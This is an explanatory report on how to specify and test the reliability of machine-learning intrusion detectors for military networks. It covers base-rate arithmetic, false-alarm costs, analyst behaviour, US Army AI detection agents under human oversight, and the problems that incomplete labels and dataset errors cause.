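# Reliability requirements for machine-learning intrusion detection in military networks with incomplete labels and shifting domains

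## Military networks and the detectors that watch them

An intrusion detector is software that monitors a computer network and raises an alert when traffic looks like an attack. James P. Anderson sketched the idea in 1980 as a set of tools to help administrators review audit trails, the logs of who had signed in and which files they had opened. Dorothy Denning published a general model of such a system in 1986. Many early detectors followed rules written by people. Many newer ones use machine learning to derive rules from examples of past traffic, and these rules are often too complicated for a person to read and check.

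Armed forces run these detectors because their networks produce far more traffic than analysts can examine. Before a commander relies on one, someone has to set limits on how often it may miss an attack or raise a false alarm, then find evidence that it stays within them. Military conditions make that evidence hard to get. Labels are incomplete because nobody has marked most of the traffic as benign or malicious. Traffic also differs between a headquarters, an exercise range and a brigade in the field, so a result from one domain may not hold in another. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift.

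### From packets to an alert

Computers exchange data in packets, small blocks that each carry a header (with the addresses of sender and receiver) and a payload (the content). A sensor on a router or switch receives a copy of the packets that pass through and groups them into flows. A flow is a summary of one connection between two machines. It records which machines connected, when, for how long, and how much data went each way. Sensors usually assign packets to the same flow if the packets share the two addresses, the two port numbers (which identify the programs at either end) and the protocol. The sensor closes the record when the connection ends or has been quiet for a set time.

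Software then converts the record into features, the numbers that a model takes as input. Typical features of a single flow include its duration, bytes sent and received, average packet size and the time between packets. Other features cover more than one flow, such as how many machines the same computer contacted in the last minute, and these often matter more. Suppose malicious software on a laptop contacts an outside server every 60 seconds to fetch instructions. Each contact produces a short flow of a few hundred bytes, and many harmless programs produce similar flows. The regular timing shows up only in a feature that covers, say, an hour of contacts between the two machines.

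The trained model f computes a score s = f(x), usually between 0 and 1, from the list of features x. The detector raises an alert when s ≥ t, where t is a threshold chosen by people. A lower t catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the flow is malicious only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right.

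Flow records leave out the payload. They take little storage and stay useful when the traffic is encrypted, but a malicious attachment that arrives over an ordinary mail connection leaves almost no trace in them. Many defenders therefore also run detectors on individual computers to read event logs of sign-ins, program starts and settings changes.

### Signatures, anomalies and classifiers

Signature matching compares traffic with a list of known attack patterns, such as a byte sequence from a piece of malware or the address of a server that attackers have used before. A match is usually good evidence of an attack, and an analyst can see exactly what caused it. But the method finds only what is on the list, and a signature always arrives some time after the attack is discovered.

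Anomaly detection does not rely on a list of known attacks, so it can detect new ones. During a learning period, the software builds a statistical model of a network's normal traffic, and afterwards it gives high scores to traffic that departs from that model. Unusual traffic is often innocent, though, such as when a unit starts an exercise or moves a server. And if an intruder was already active during the learning period, the model treats the intruder's traffic as normal.

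Supervised classification trains a model on network flows that people have labelled benign or malicious. Training adjusts the model's scores to separate the two groups as well as possible, and the model then scores new flows by which group they resemble. This tends to work well on attacks like those in the training examples. However, it needs many labelled attacks, which few organisations have for their own networks, and its score for an unfamiliar attack may mean very little.

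A signature matcher would flag the infected laptop if the outside server's address were on its list. An anomaly detector would catch it if nothing else on the network made connections at such regular intervals, but programs that check for updates often do. A classifier would catch it if the training examples included malware with similar behavior. Deployed systems commonly combine these methods.

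Attackers who use a technique called "living off the land" are hard for all of these detectors to catch. They use the administration tools already installed on a network and bring in little or no malware, so each step resembles an administrator's ordinary work. The technique drew wide attention in May 2023 with the disclosure of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had penetrated critical infrastructure in the United States. According to DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*, the government was still finding remnants of the group more than a year later.

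### Training, test and live data

Developers fit a model to training data and measure it on test data held back from training, because a model can do well on flows that it has in effect memorised. Flows from a single campaign (one intruder's connected series of actions) resemble one another, so splitting them between the training and test sets makes the test easier than it looks. Labels for both sets come from attacks that testers staged or from analysts who investigated past incidents.

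Live data is the traffic that the detector meets in service, and it arrives without labels. For every flow, the detector's decision has one of four outcomes:

| | Detector raises an alert | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Flow is malicious** | True alarm | Miss |
| **Flow is benign** | False alarm | Correct silence |

On test data, developers can count all four outcomes. On live data, analysts who follow up the alerts can usually sort the true alarms from the false ones, but nobody routinely checks the traffic that raised no alert, so a miss looks the same as a correct silence until something else exposes the intruder. On a network that carries 10 million flows a day, of which 100 are malicious, almost every decision is a correct silence, and even a tiny error rate on benign flows can produce more false alarms than there are malicious flows.

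### Three kinds of military network

Enterprise networks connect offices, depots, hospitals and headquarters at fixed sites. The largest American example is the Department of Defense Information Network (DODIN), which supports over three million users a day, according to Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command integrates generative AI for enhanced cybersecurity operations*. Its traffic is much like a large company's, with email, web pages, shared files, sign-ins and software updates that rise and fall with the working day. Links are fast, and defenders can store long histories in one place. Defenders can also monitor some parts of the network more closely than others. Morgan Adamski, then executive director of US Cyber Command, described a monitoring tool the command placed at key segments of the DODIN where known adversary tactics might appear.

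Deployed tactical networks connect command posts, vehicles and soldiers by radio and satellite. The links have low bandwidth and drop out, and an enemy may jam them. Position reports and short messages make up much of the traffic, with bursts of imagery or video when the link allows. A dropped link breaks one long connection into several short flows and fills the record with repeated attempts to reconnect, which can resemble an attacker scanning for machines. Machines join, leave and change address as units move. Alerts and logs share the limited bandwidth with orders and requests for fire, so a sensor may be able to send only summaries to analysts elsewhere.

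The US Army is putting much more software onto networks of this kind. Its Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) connects weapons, sensors and applications through a shared network, and the Army has given the software to soldiers of the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Military Times, 2026) reports that delivery to I Corps, which commands forces in the Indo-Pacific, will test the system across thousands of miles and over contested links. Army officials told Axios that the platform can quickly isolate suspicious software before it spreads, and that Army Cyber Command has assessed the platform's defences alongside the past year's testing (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026).

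Vehicles and aircraft contain their own networks. MIL-STD-1553, a US military standard from 1973, describes a shared cable, or data bus, that links devices such as navigation units, displays and weapon stations at one million bits per second. One device, the bus controller, directs up to 31 terminals, which transmit only on its command. A terminal answers a command within microseconds with a status word and, if the command asks for data, up to 32 words of 16 bits each. The standard includes no check on who sent a command, so a compromised device on the cable can imitate the controller.

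Such a bus has no internet-style connections and therefore no flows in the ordinary sense. A detector has to work from individual messages, using the command, the destination terminal and the time since the last message. The controller repeats a fixed schedule, so normal traffic is far more predictable than in an office, which suits anomaly detection. However, the schedule can change with the phase of a mission, and a model trained on routine flights may raise alarms during a weapons release if its training data included none. A detector built for a headquarters would need new features and new training data before it could run on this kind of bus.

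### Who handles the alerts

Alerts normally go to analysts in an operations centre, who triage them by checking the machine, its user and other recent events, then close each alert or pass it on. More experienced staff investigate the remaining alerts and decide whether to block an address, disconnect a computer or keep watching the intruder for a while. The US military also has specialist units called Cyber Protection Teams, which defend chosen systems and hunt for intruders whether or not an alert has fired. *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026) describes soldiers of one such team practising the defence of networks used to move forces, control airfields and support medical care.

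### What the US Army uses in late 2026

The Army collects much of its security data in Gabriel Nimbus, a large data platform that its cyber forces use for defensive operations, user activity monitoring and threat hunting. In 2026 Army Cyber Command added the AI tools NimbusAI, which organises analysts' workflow, and GuardianGPT, which lets them query the data in plain language. Captain Ryan Brown, who leads the platform's integration, said in *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) that soldiers now spend less effort digging for threats and more on assessing threats the system has already identified. People still choose the response, but the software now does part of the search, so an attack it fails to flag may get no human attention.

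Panoptic Junction, another Army tool, first reads a system's authorisation records and intelligence about current threats to identify which risks apply to that part of the network. Other AI functions then use those risks to prioritise their search of event logs for anomalies and malicious activity. Roman (2025), in *Forging the Future*, put the tool's success rate in detecting malicious activity at 87% in the prototype phase. In October 2026 Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, gave a figure of roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

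Neither figure came with a false-alarm rate, the number of attacks it was based on, or an explanation of how testers counted them. Maria Barrett, the general who then led Army Cyber Command, told DefenseScoop that the prototype's missed detections were either unsuccessful attacks or behaviour that could be classed as benign. That may well be right, but it shows how much a detection figure depends on who decides what counts as an attack and when they decide it. One aim of the pilot that followed was to reduce false positives.

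Army Cyber Command has also built AI agents, programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out a series of steps with other software. A small unit called Task Force Lexington began the work in April 2026. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* that by August it had 17 "agentic mission elements", along with cyber protection elements, searching the DODIN every day. By October the command had mapped out agents for every role in a Cyber Protection Team. An agent that reads logs and reports an intruder acts as a detector, and its decisions have the same four outcomes as any other detector's.

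Each agent trains for a work role that a human would otherwise fill and starts in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a working environment. Agents then move to the Army's part of the DODIN, where people check their work daily and retrain them after mistakes. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that a governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may eventually do unsupervised. Eubank told the Association of the United States Army's conference in October that, for now, all of the work has a human in the loop. The command intends to loosen the limits gradually as the agents prove reliable.

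Project Griffin aims for agents that act more independently. In August 2026 the Army asked companies for agents that would take in its network sensor feeds and take defensive actions themselves, through a central decision-making component called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). The call drew 108 submissions, which the Army cut to ten and then to two. On 26 October it announced the winners, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, according to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*. The two awards total $2.6 million and pay for a pilot, not a fielded system, as Harper (2026) reported in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*. World Wide Technology is working with a firm called Crogl to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams already use. Pugh had told the October conference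 that these first awards would cover the "take action element", a response within parameters that a human operator sets, according to MeriTalk (2026).

### From advising analysts to acting alone

The case for automatic response rests on speed. On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that attackers were using AI agents against federal agencies and others, with familiar techniques but at greater speed and on more targets. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* also cited research by the security company Elastic showing that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, so an alert that waits an hour in a queue is of little use. Even so, Brian Hermann, who buys cyber tools for the Defense Information Systems Agency, said in June that the department was not yet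 ready to let AI make defensive decisions alone at scale, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80%*.

When a detector only advises, a false alarm wastes some of an analyst's time. The analyst might find that the suspicious laptop is running a new update program and close the alert. If software acts on the same alert, it may cut a supply depot off from the units that order from it. If analysts discarded 99 of every 100 false alarms before anyone blocked anything, removing them while keeping the same detector and threshold would make wrongful blocks a hundred times as common. Keeping wrongful blocks at the old number would require cutting the false-alarm rate to a hundredth of what it was. Raising the threshold would help, but the detector would miss more attacks.

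An attacker can also turn automatic response against the defender. If they learn which traffic triggers a block, they can send similar traffic that seems to come from an important server, and the defender's software then disconnects that server.

DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* lists several safeguards that the Army asked for in its call for IRON. Administrators must be able to set and audit the "confidence thresholds" that govern how strongly the software may respond. A "master kill switch" must stop pending higher-tier actions within seconds, an "undo" function must reverse commands, and an audit trail must record every action. The possible actions range from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities, and they do not all need the same reliability. Wrongly blocking one outside address for ten minutes may be acceptable when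 the aim is to stop intruders, but a faulty patch on a command post's servers would not be.

These safeguards do more to limit the damage from errors than to make errors rare. Undoing a block restores the connection, but it does not recover the time lost while a request for medical evacuation went undelivered. The kill switch works only if someone notices the problem first, and Griffin is meant to act before a person could. A 95% confidence threshold gives real protection only if, on the network where the software runs and not just the one where its developers tested it, at least about 95% of the cases above the threshold are attacks.

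## What reliability means for a deployed detector

A detector is reliable if it meets stated limits on missed attacks and false alarms, in a stated domain and over a stated period, with evidence that reaches a stated level of confidence. A claim that omits any of these parts is hard to check. A detector that catches 90% of attacks might also flag half of all benign traffic, and a result from March may no longer hold in October. A small test can also make a weak detector look good. A detector that catches 70% of attacks in the long run has about a 15% chance of catching at least nine in a test of ten attacks.

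The limits apply to two rates. The detection rate is the share of real attacks that raise an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign flows that raise one. Research papers often use these names for other quantities. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that some papers computed the "false-alarm rate" as the share of alerts that are false, and others as the share of attacks missed. On the example network of 10 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, the same detector can have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% when computed as a share of benign flows and 99% when computed as a share of alerts.

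According to *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti, 2022), training and testing a detector on the same dataset shows only that it works on the network and against the attacks in that dataset. A reliability claim therefore has to specify which network and attacks it covers.

### Accuracy, calibration, robustness and availability

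Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. On the example network, a detector that never raises an alert classifies 9,999,900 of the 10 million flows correctly, so it is 99.999% accurate. A detector that catches 99 of the 100 malicious flows and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones is 99.9% accurate. The detector that catches nothing scores higher because almost all flows are benign, so accuracy depends mostly on how a detector handles benign traffic. For this reason, Erbacher, of the US Army Research Laboratory, called accuracy "completely irrelevant" to cybersecurity.

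Accuracy figures also vary with how researchers run their tests. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, compared studies of detection algorithms and found conflicting rankings. In one study, random forests (large collections of decision trees) scored 99.9% and neural networks 98%, while in others neural networks ranked first. Le concluded that differences in test design explain the conflict better than differences between the algorithms do.

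A well-calibrated detector can be useless. If one flow in 100,000 is malicious, a detector that gives every flow a score of 0.00001 is correct on average but can't separate attacks from benign traffic. Suppose another detector scores every attack at 0.3 and every benign flow at 0.1. Its scores are badly wrong as probabilities, but a threshold of 0.2 separates the two groups perfectly.

Rare attacks also make calibration harder to measure. The commonly used Brier score averages the squared gap between each score and the outcome, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for anything else. If one flow in 100,000 is an attack, a detector that scores every flow at 0 gets 0.00001, where 0 is the best possible result. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving true alerts as a group the same weight as false alerts, so that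 scoring everything at 0 produces an error of 0.5. However, scoring everything at 0.5 produces an error of only 0.25, even where far fewer than half of the alerts are real. The balanced version therefore rewards separating true alerts from false ones more than it rewards correct probabilities.

A detector is robust if its output stays the same when an attacker alters traffic to avoid detection. A detector that never alerts is perfectly robust, although it catches nothing. A useful detector may lack robustness if, for example, it catches malware that contacts its server every 60 seconds but misses the same malware once the attacker adds random delays.

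Availability is the share of time that the detector is running and receiving traffic. High availability doesn't ensure that a detector catches intruders, but even an accurate model misses attacks while its sensor's link is down. A detector that catches 95% of attacks while available, but is available only 90% of the time, catches about 86% overall if attacks are equally likely during outages. It catches a smaller share if attackers can cause outages and attack during them.

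### Precision and the base rate

Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. It depends on the detector and also on how common attacks are. Let p be the prevalence (the share of all flows that are malicious), d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. Malicious flows that raise an alert make up p × d of all traffic, and benign flows that raise one make up (1 − p) × a. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an alert is real:

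precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

On the example network, p is 0.00001. With a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector raises 99 true alerts a day and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is about 1%. The table keeps the detection rate at 99% and varies the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
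| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 91% |

Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help, since it would add only one true alert a day. Precision reaches one half when false and true alerts are equal in number, which requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000.

Erbacher used a published working rate of 12 alerts an hour for each analyst. At that rate, the 10,099 daily alerts from a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would need about 35 analysts on duty at all hours. Erbacher's own example was a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, with a detector that judges every packet and wrongly flags 0.37% of them. That network would need about 37,000 analysts on each shift. No operations centre reviews packets one at a time, so this figure is a poor guide to real staffing, but it shows that a false-alarm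 rate that looks small in a paper can make a detector unusable in service.

Precision measured on a test set does not carry over to a live network with fewer attacks. Erbacher cites test data in which 40% of the items were attacks. With that mix, the detector that has 1% precision on the example network would have a precision above 99.8%. If malicious flows on the example network became a hundred times as common in wartime, the same detector's precision there would rise from 1% to about 50% without any change to the software.

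The absence of an alert can also be falsely reassuring. In the example, one of the almost 10 million flows that raised no alert is malicious, so 99.99999% of those flows are benign. But 99.999% of all flows are benign even without a detector. A commander can't tell from either percentage whether an intruder is inside the network.

### Axelsson's argument

In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to a small office network. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging a test for it. The argument rests on four premises:

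- The computers produce 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day.
- Intruders make no more than about two attempts a day.
- Each attempt affects about ten records, an estimate from an earlier study of intrusions on Sun computers.
- One security officer with other duties handles the alarms, and will lose faith in them if half or more are false.

When 20 records in a million are malicious, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 makes a third of the alarms false, even if the detector catches every malicious record. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision falls to 58%. If the detector raises 100 false alarms a day and there are at most two real intrusions, precision is about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

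The formula follows from the definition of probability, but its premises are open to dispute. Axelsson described the probabilities as subjective, and the limit on the officer's patience came from studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. No comparable experiments existed in computer security. Axelsson also acknowledged choosing ten records as the unit of analysis for convenience.

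Results published at the time partly supported the argument. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for the office network, although the best came close to the required rate. More than twenty years later, Erbacher put most machine-learning detectors at around 1 false alarm in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000.

### Flows, machines and campaigns

One objection to counting flows is that defenders want to find intruders, and an intruder's campaign usually produces many flows. A detector that misses most flows may therefore still do well against campaigns. If a campaign has 20 flows and the detector has an independent 10% chance of catching each one, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one. But if all 20 flows come from the same tool and look alike, the detector may miss them all for the same reason, and its chance of catching at least one could stay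 near 10%.

Counting flows can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 99 of the day's 100 malicious flows come from one noisy scan and the last comes from a different intruder who is quietly copying files. A detector that catches only the scan catches 99% of the malicious flows but only 50% of the campaigns, and the campaign it misses is probably the more important one.

Counting machines instead of flows does not remove the false-alarm problem, although the objection is right about detection. Suppose the example network has 20,000 machines with 500 flows a day each, and intruders are active on ten of them. One machine in 2,000 is compromised, a much higher prevalence than one flow in 100,000. If a detector flagged 90% of compromised machines and 0.1% of clean ones each day, it would raise nine true alerts and 20 false ones, for a precision of 31%.

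A false-positive rate of 0.1% is much harder to achieve per machine than per flow. A detector that wrongly flags one benign flow in 1,000, at random, will flag nearly 7,900 clean machines (39%) at least once a day. In practice false alarms cluster on certain machines, so the number would be lower, but still far above the 20 machines that a 0.1% rate allows. Counting the false alerts that reach an analyst each day avoids this confusion, because the count means the same thing whatever unit the detector judges.

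### Combining alerts

Defenders can also raise precision by looking at several alerts together. If the chance of an attack is 1% after one alert, a second alert with independent errors multiplies the odds by 990 (the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate), which raises the chance to about 91%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposed waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. But the errors are often not independent. If a harmless update program triggers a false alert at nine o'clock, it will trigger the same one at ten, so the second alert adds no evidence.

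Uetz and colleagues tested risk-based alerting, which scores each alert by its severity and its relation to other alerts. Scores rise when many alerts, or many different types of alert, occur close together on one machine. They also rise when an alert is of a rare type or does not recur at regular intervals. The test used eight sets of alerts from one company network and four test environments. To imitate use on a new network, they set the weights for scoring each set using only the other seven.

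In one set of 44 true and 9,142 false alerts, the highest-scoring tenth contained 43 of the true ones, which raised precision from about 0.5% to 5%. In another set, with 51 true and 1,768 false alerts, the top tenth contained 50 of the true ones, and precision rose from about 3% to 27%. These are large gains for a method that needs no training data, but keeping a tenth of the alerts can raise precision at most tenfold. If the method did as well on the example network, it would leave about 1,000 alerts a day, roughly nine in ten of them false.

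The results also depended on scoring each alert using later alerts as well as earlier ones. When Uetz and colleagues allowed only earlier alerts, the average chance that a true alert outranked a false one fell from 92% to 75%. For the set with 51 true alerts, it fell to 60%, close to the 50% expected from random order. An analyst who can wait half a day gets most of the benefit, but software that must block an intruder within minutes does not. Ranking also cannot recover an attack that raised no alert, as *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) notes.

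Many teams tell a noisy detection rule to ignore the program that keeps triggering it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced such exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% were still in force after three years. Of the exclusions that relied on a file's name or location, 64% would let an attacker without special privileges get a program past the rule by choosing a suitable filename.

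SigmaHQ's rules are handwritten, so the figures may not hold for learned detectors, but analysts face the same pressure wherever they can mute an alert. Each exclusion may be sensible when someone adds it, but together they may make a detection rate measured at the start of the year out of date by the end.

### How analysts treat false alarms

Axelsson had to rely on evidence about people in factories and on ships. Better evidence now exists, though the studies are small. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven operations centres, one of them in British defence. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false but that staff still had to look at them.

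Most of those alarms were what another participant called benign triggers, where the rule matched what its author intended but the activity was legitimate. One analyst described a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale set off an alarm, because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran quote measurements from one operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 49% were correct matches on legitimate business activity, and 0.01% were true attacks.

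When benign activity triggers an alert, the vendor may fairly say that the tool worked as designed. That matters less to the analyst, who still spends time checking the alert and finds no intruder.

Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they lost trust in alarms that came with no explanation, and had more respect for those that combined several sources. The paper cites the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool found the malware and raised an alarm, and staff in Bangalore passed it to a second centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. Overload is one plausible explanation for the lack of action, but a single case cannot establish it. A 2019 interview study even found that analysts did not regard false positives as a major problem.

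More recently, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) measured analysts' decisions instead of their opinions. Twelve analysts had half an hour to judge six past cases from their own operations centre. They classified 60 of the 72 cases correctly, or 83%, but gave a correct explanation for only 22. One case was a real connection to an attacker's control server, which three of the 12 analysts dismissed as a false alarm.

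If that result held more widely, a detector that caught 99% of attacks would lead to action on only about 74% of them. This figure is rough because it is based on twelve people's responses to one alert. The network's defences had also already blocked the connection, which may have made it look harmless. However, two of the six cases were real, and on a network where only one alert in a hundred is real, analysts have far more reason to expect a false alarm and might dismiss more real alerts.

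### What the two errors cost

The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. Let M be the harm from a miss, F the harm from a false alarm, and q the probability that a given flow is malicious. Acting on the flow is worthwhile when qM > (1 − q)F, or equivalently q > F / (F + M).

Suppose that a five-minute review by an analyst carries a loss of 1 unit, a missed malicious flow a loss of 1,000, and a wrongful block a loss of 500 because it cuts someone off from a system they need. With these invented figures, sending a flow to an analyst makes sense if the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%, and blocking it automatically makes sense only above 33%. The table gives the daily loss on the example network, with a detection rate of 99% in every case.

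| False-alarm rate | An analyst reviews each alert | Software blocks at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11,100 | 5,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,200 | 51,000 |

With no detector, the 100 missed flows would cause a loss of 100,000. A detector with 1% precision is therefore well worth having if enough analysts can review its alerts. If the same detector blocks flows automatically, it causes fifty times as much loss as having no detector. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, automatic blocking is better than having no detector, though human review still results in a smaller loss.

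The calculation favours review by analysts, because it assumes that they recognise every real attack and respond in time. If they dismissed a quarter of the true alerts, the cost of review at the higher false-alarm rate would rise from 11,100 to about 36,000. Delay would raise it further, since intruders may use stolen credentials within minutes. The calculation therefore understates the case for automatic blocking in an organisation that cannot respond quickly.

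The harm from an interruption also depends on the mission. Losing a file server for five minutes may not matter at a depot, but could matter a great deal to a unit requesting fire support. Many organisations have not used automatic responses they already own because they fear such disruption. Target's tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues considered this normal, since most operations centres distrusted automated decisions that might disrupt business.

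### A requirement for the example network

From here on, the example network requires a detector that meets two limits over the coming year. The detector must raise an alert on at least 90% of campaigns within 24 hours of the intruder's first malicious flow, and it must raise no more than 100 false alerts a day on average. Tests must show with 95% confidence that it meets both limits.

The detection limit is measured in campaigns so that detecting a noisy scan cannot offset missing an espionage campaign. A campaign that begins while the detector is out of service still counts. The 24-hour limit leaves time to combine alerts and suits a detector that advises analysts. Software that blocks intruders automatically would need a limit of minutes.

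Reviewing 100 false alerts at five minutes each takes about eight hours, roughly one analyst's shift. At 10 million flows a day, staying within that shift requires a false-alarm rate of no more than about 1 in 100,000. Benign triggers count as false alerts because they take the same time to review. This limit caps the workload but does not guarantee high precision. If five campaigns began each day and most raised a single alert, only about 4% of alerts would be real, not far from the 2% at which Axelsson expected people to stop caring.

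At 95% confidence, a detector that actually breaks either limit must have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This does not mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of meeting both limits, because that chance also depends on what share of the detectors submitted for testing meet them.

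## Incomplete labels and what they hide

Testing the example network's detector against its two limits requires labels that show which flows were malicious, which campaign each malicious flow belonged to and when that campaign began. But the network carries 3.65 billion flows a year, and analysts examine few beyond those that raise alerts. Testers therefore have to make an assumption about the unexamined flows, usually that they were benign.

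### How labels fall short

In positive-unlabelled data, some attacks are labelled and everything else is unknown. A well-known example is UGR'16, real traffic that the University of Granada recorded at an internet provider in 2016. The university labelled the attacks it knew about and called the rest "background". fkie-cad, a German cyber-defence research group, describes these as flows where "no one really knows" what they are.

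Other collections have no examples of some kinds of attack. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) reviews 89 public collections and cites an earlier estimate that such data cover only 33% of known attacks. More examples of the covered attacks would make a test more precise but provide no direct evidence about the other two thirds.

Labels can also arrive late. Suppose that 20 campaigns begin in March and a detector catches 12 of them, which analysts confirm at once. In April, its measured detection rate for March is 100%, because no one knows about the other eight campaigns. If five of those come to light over the next year, the measured rate falls to 71%, still above the true rate of 60%. Recent results tend to look too good because the attacks a detector catches are the first to get labels.

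Some labels are wrong. A common way to label test traffic is to mark as malicious everything that passes between the attacker's machine and the victim's during an attack, even though some of it may be harmless background traffic. If the recorded start time is a few minutes late, the opening of the attack is labeled benign.

Even an expert cannot judge some traffic. An administrator who signs in to a server at three in the morning produces much the same flow record as an intruder with the administrator's password. More time would not help, because the record does not show who was typing. Goldschmidt and Chudá add that behaviour normal on one network may be suspicious on another, and that detectors can give contradictory verdicts on the same traffic. The survey *Intrusion Detection under Incomplete Information* (2026) includes abstaining and passing a case on among the outputs a detector may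 need, but datasets with only two labels cannot represent either.

### Where defence labels come from

Red teams, who attack a network with permission, can supply some of the most trustworthy labels because they know which machines they attacked, when and how. Their logs support a fair estimate of the detection rate for the techniques they used, but a real adversary may use others. The logs also cover only the red team's actions, so a real intruder who was active at the same time would count as benign.

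Signature alerts take much less work to collect, because software produces them continuously. *Generating Labeled Flow Data from MAWILab Traces for Network Intrusion Detection* (Kim, Sim and Choi, 2018) infers labels for flows by combining packet data with intrusion detector logs. This method can label large amounts of traffic quickly, but the labels include the detectors' false alarms and omit whatever the detectors missed.

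Incident reports cover real intruders, including some that no detector caught, but investigators write them for purposes other than labeling. A report may describe a compromised server in detail without listing the flows involved, and it may give the exact date of discovery but only an approximate date of entry. Such a report would be hard to use for checking whether the example network met its limit of 24 hours from the first malicious flow.

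Exercises and simulations offer more control. *Datasets are not Enough* (2021), a paper on labelling network traffic, cites a 2009 proposal to record cyber-warfare competitions for this purpose. A European Defence Fund project produced a newer example, *The AInception Dataset*, from three simulated military scenarios. In one, an intruder breaks into the facility that controls border-surveillance drones and later crashes a drone. In another, armoured vehicles escort buses of evacuees to an airport and report to headquarters by satellite. The dataset has 15 simulations, lasting from hours to six days, with timelines of the attacks and alerts from a signature-based detector. Although the researchers staged everything, the dataset's description lists labelled events only "where available".

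Secrecy keeps many labels from the people who need them. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that recordings of real network traffic contain addresses and message contents that owners cannot freely share, and that removing these makes the data less useful. A military incident report may also reveal which weakness let the intruder in and how the defenders noticed, so its owner may classify it more highly than the traffic it describes. A contractor could then receive a recording that contains an attack without the report that identifies the attack.

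### Errors in public datasets

Researchers who cannot get military data often use public datasets, but the labels are less dependable than the datasets' wide use suggests. CICIDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, contains about 2.8 million flows from five days of simulated office activity and attacks. Its makers labelled each flow by its addresses and time. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) re-examined the original packets and rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the records.

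Many of the errors came from the program that turned packets into flows. A TCP connection ends when both sides have signalled that they are finished, but the program closed its record after the first signal. The last few packets of a connection therefore became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These leftover flows made up about a quarter of the dataset. They also sometimes caused the program to swap the sender and receiver of a later flow, and some attacks were then labelled benign.

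Other flows were labelled as attacks but contained none. The server controlling the infected machines rejected about two in three of their attempts to contact it. Engelen and colleagues relabelled the rejected attempts, which cut the botnet class from 2,208 flows to 738. Only 27 of the 679 flows labelled as cross-site scripting, a type of attack on web pages, remained in that class.

They then trained a random forest on each version of the data. It caught 40% of the botnet flows after they repaired the flows, and 99% after they also relabelled the empty connections. On the original data, the model had learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic. Its overall accuracy did not reveal this problem, because it was 99% on every version.

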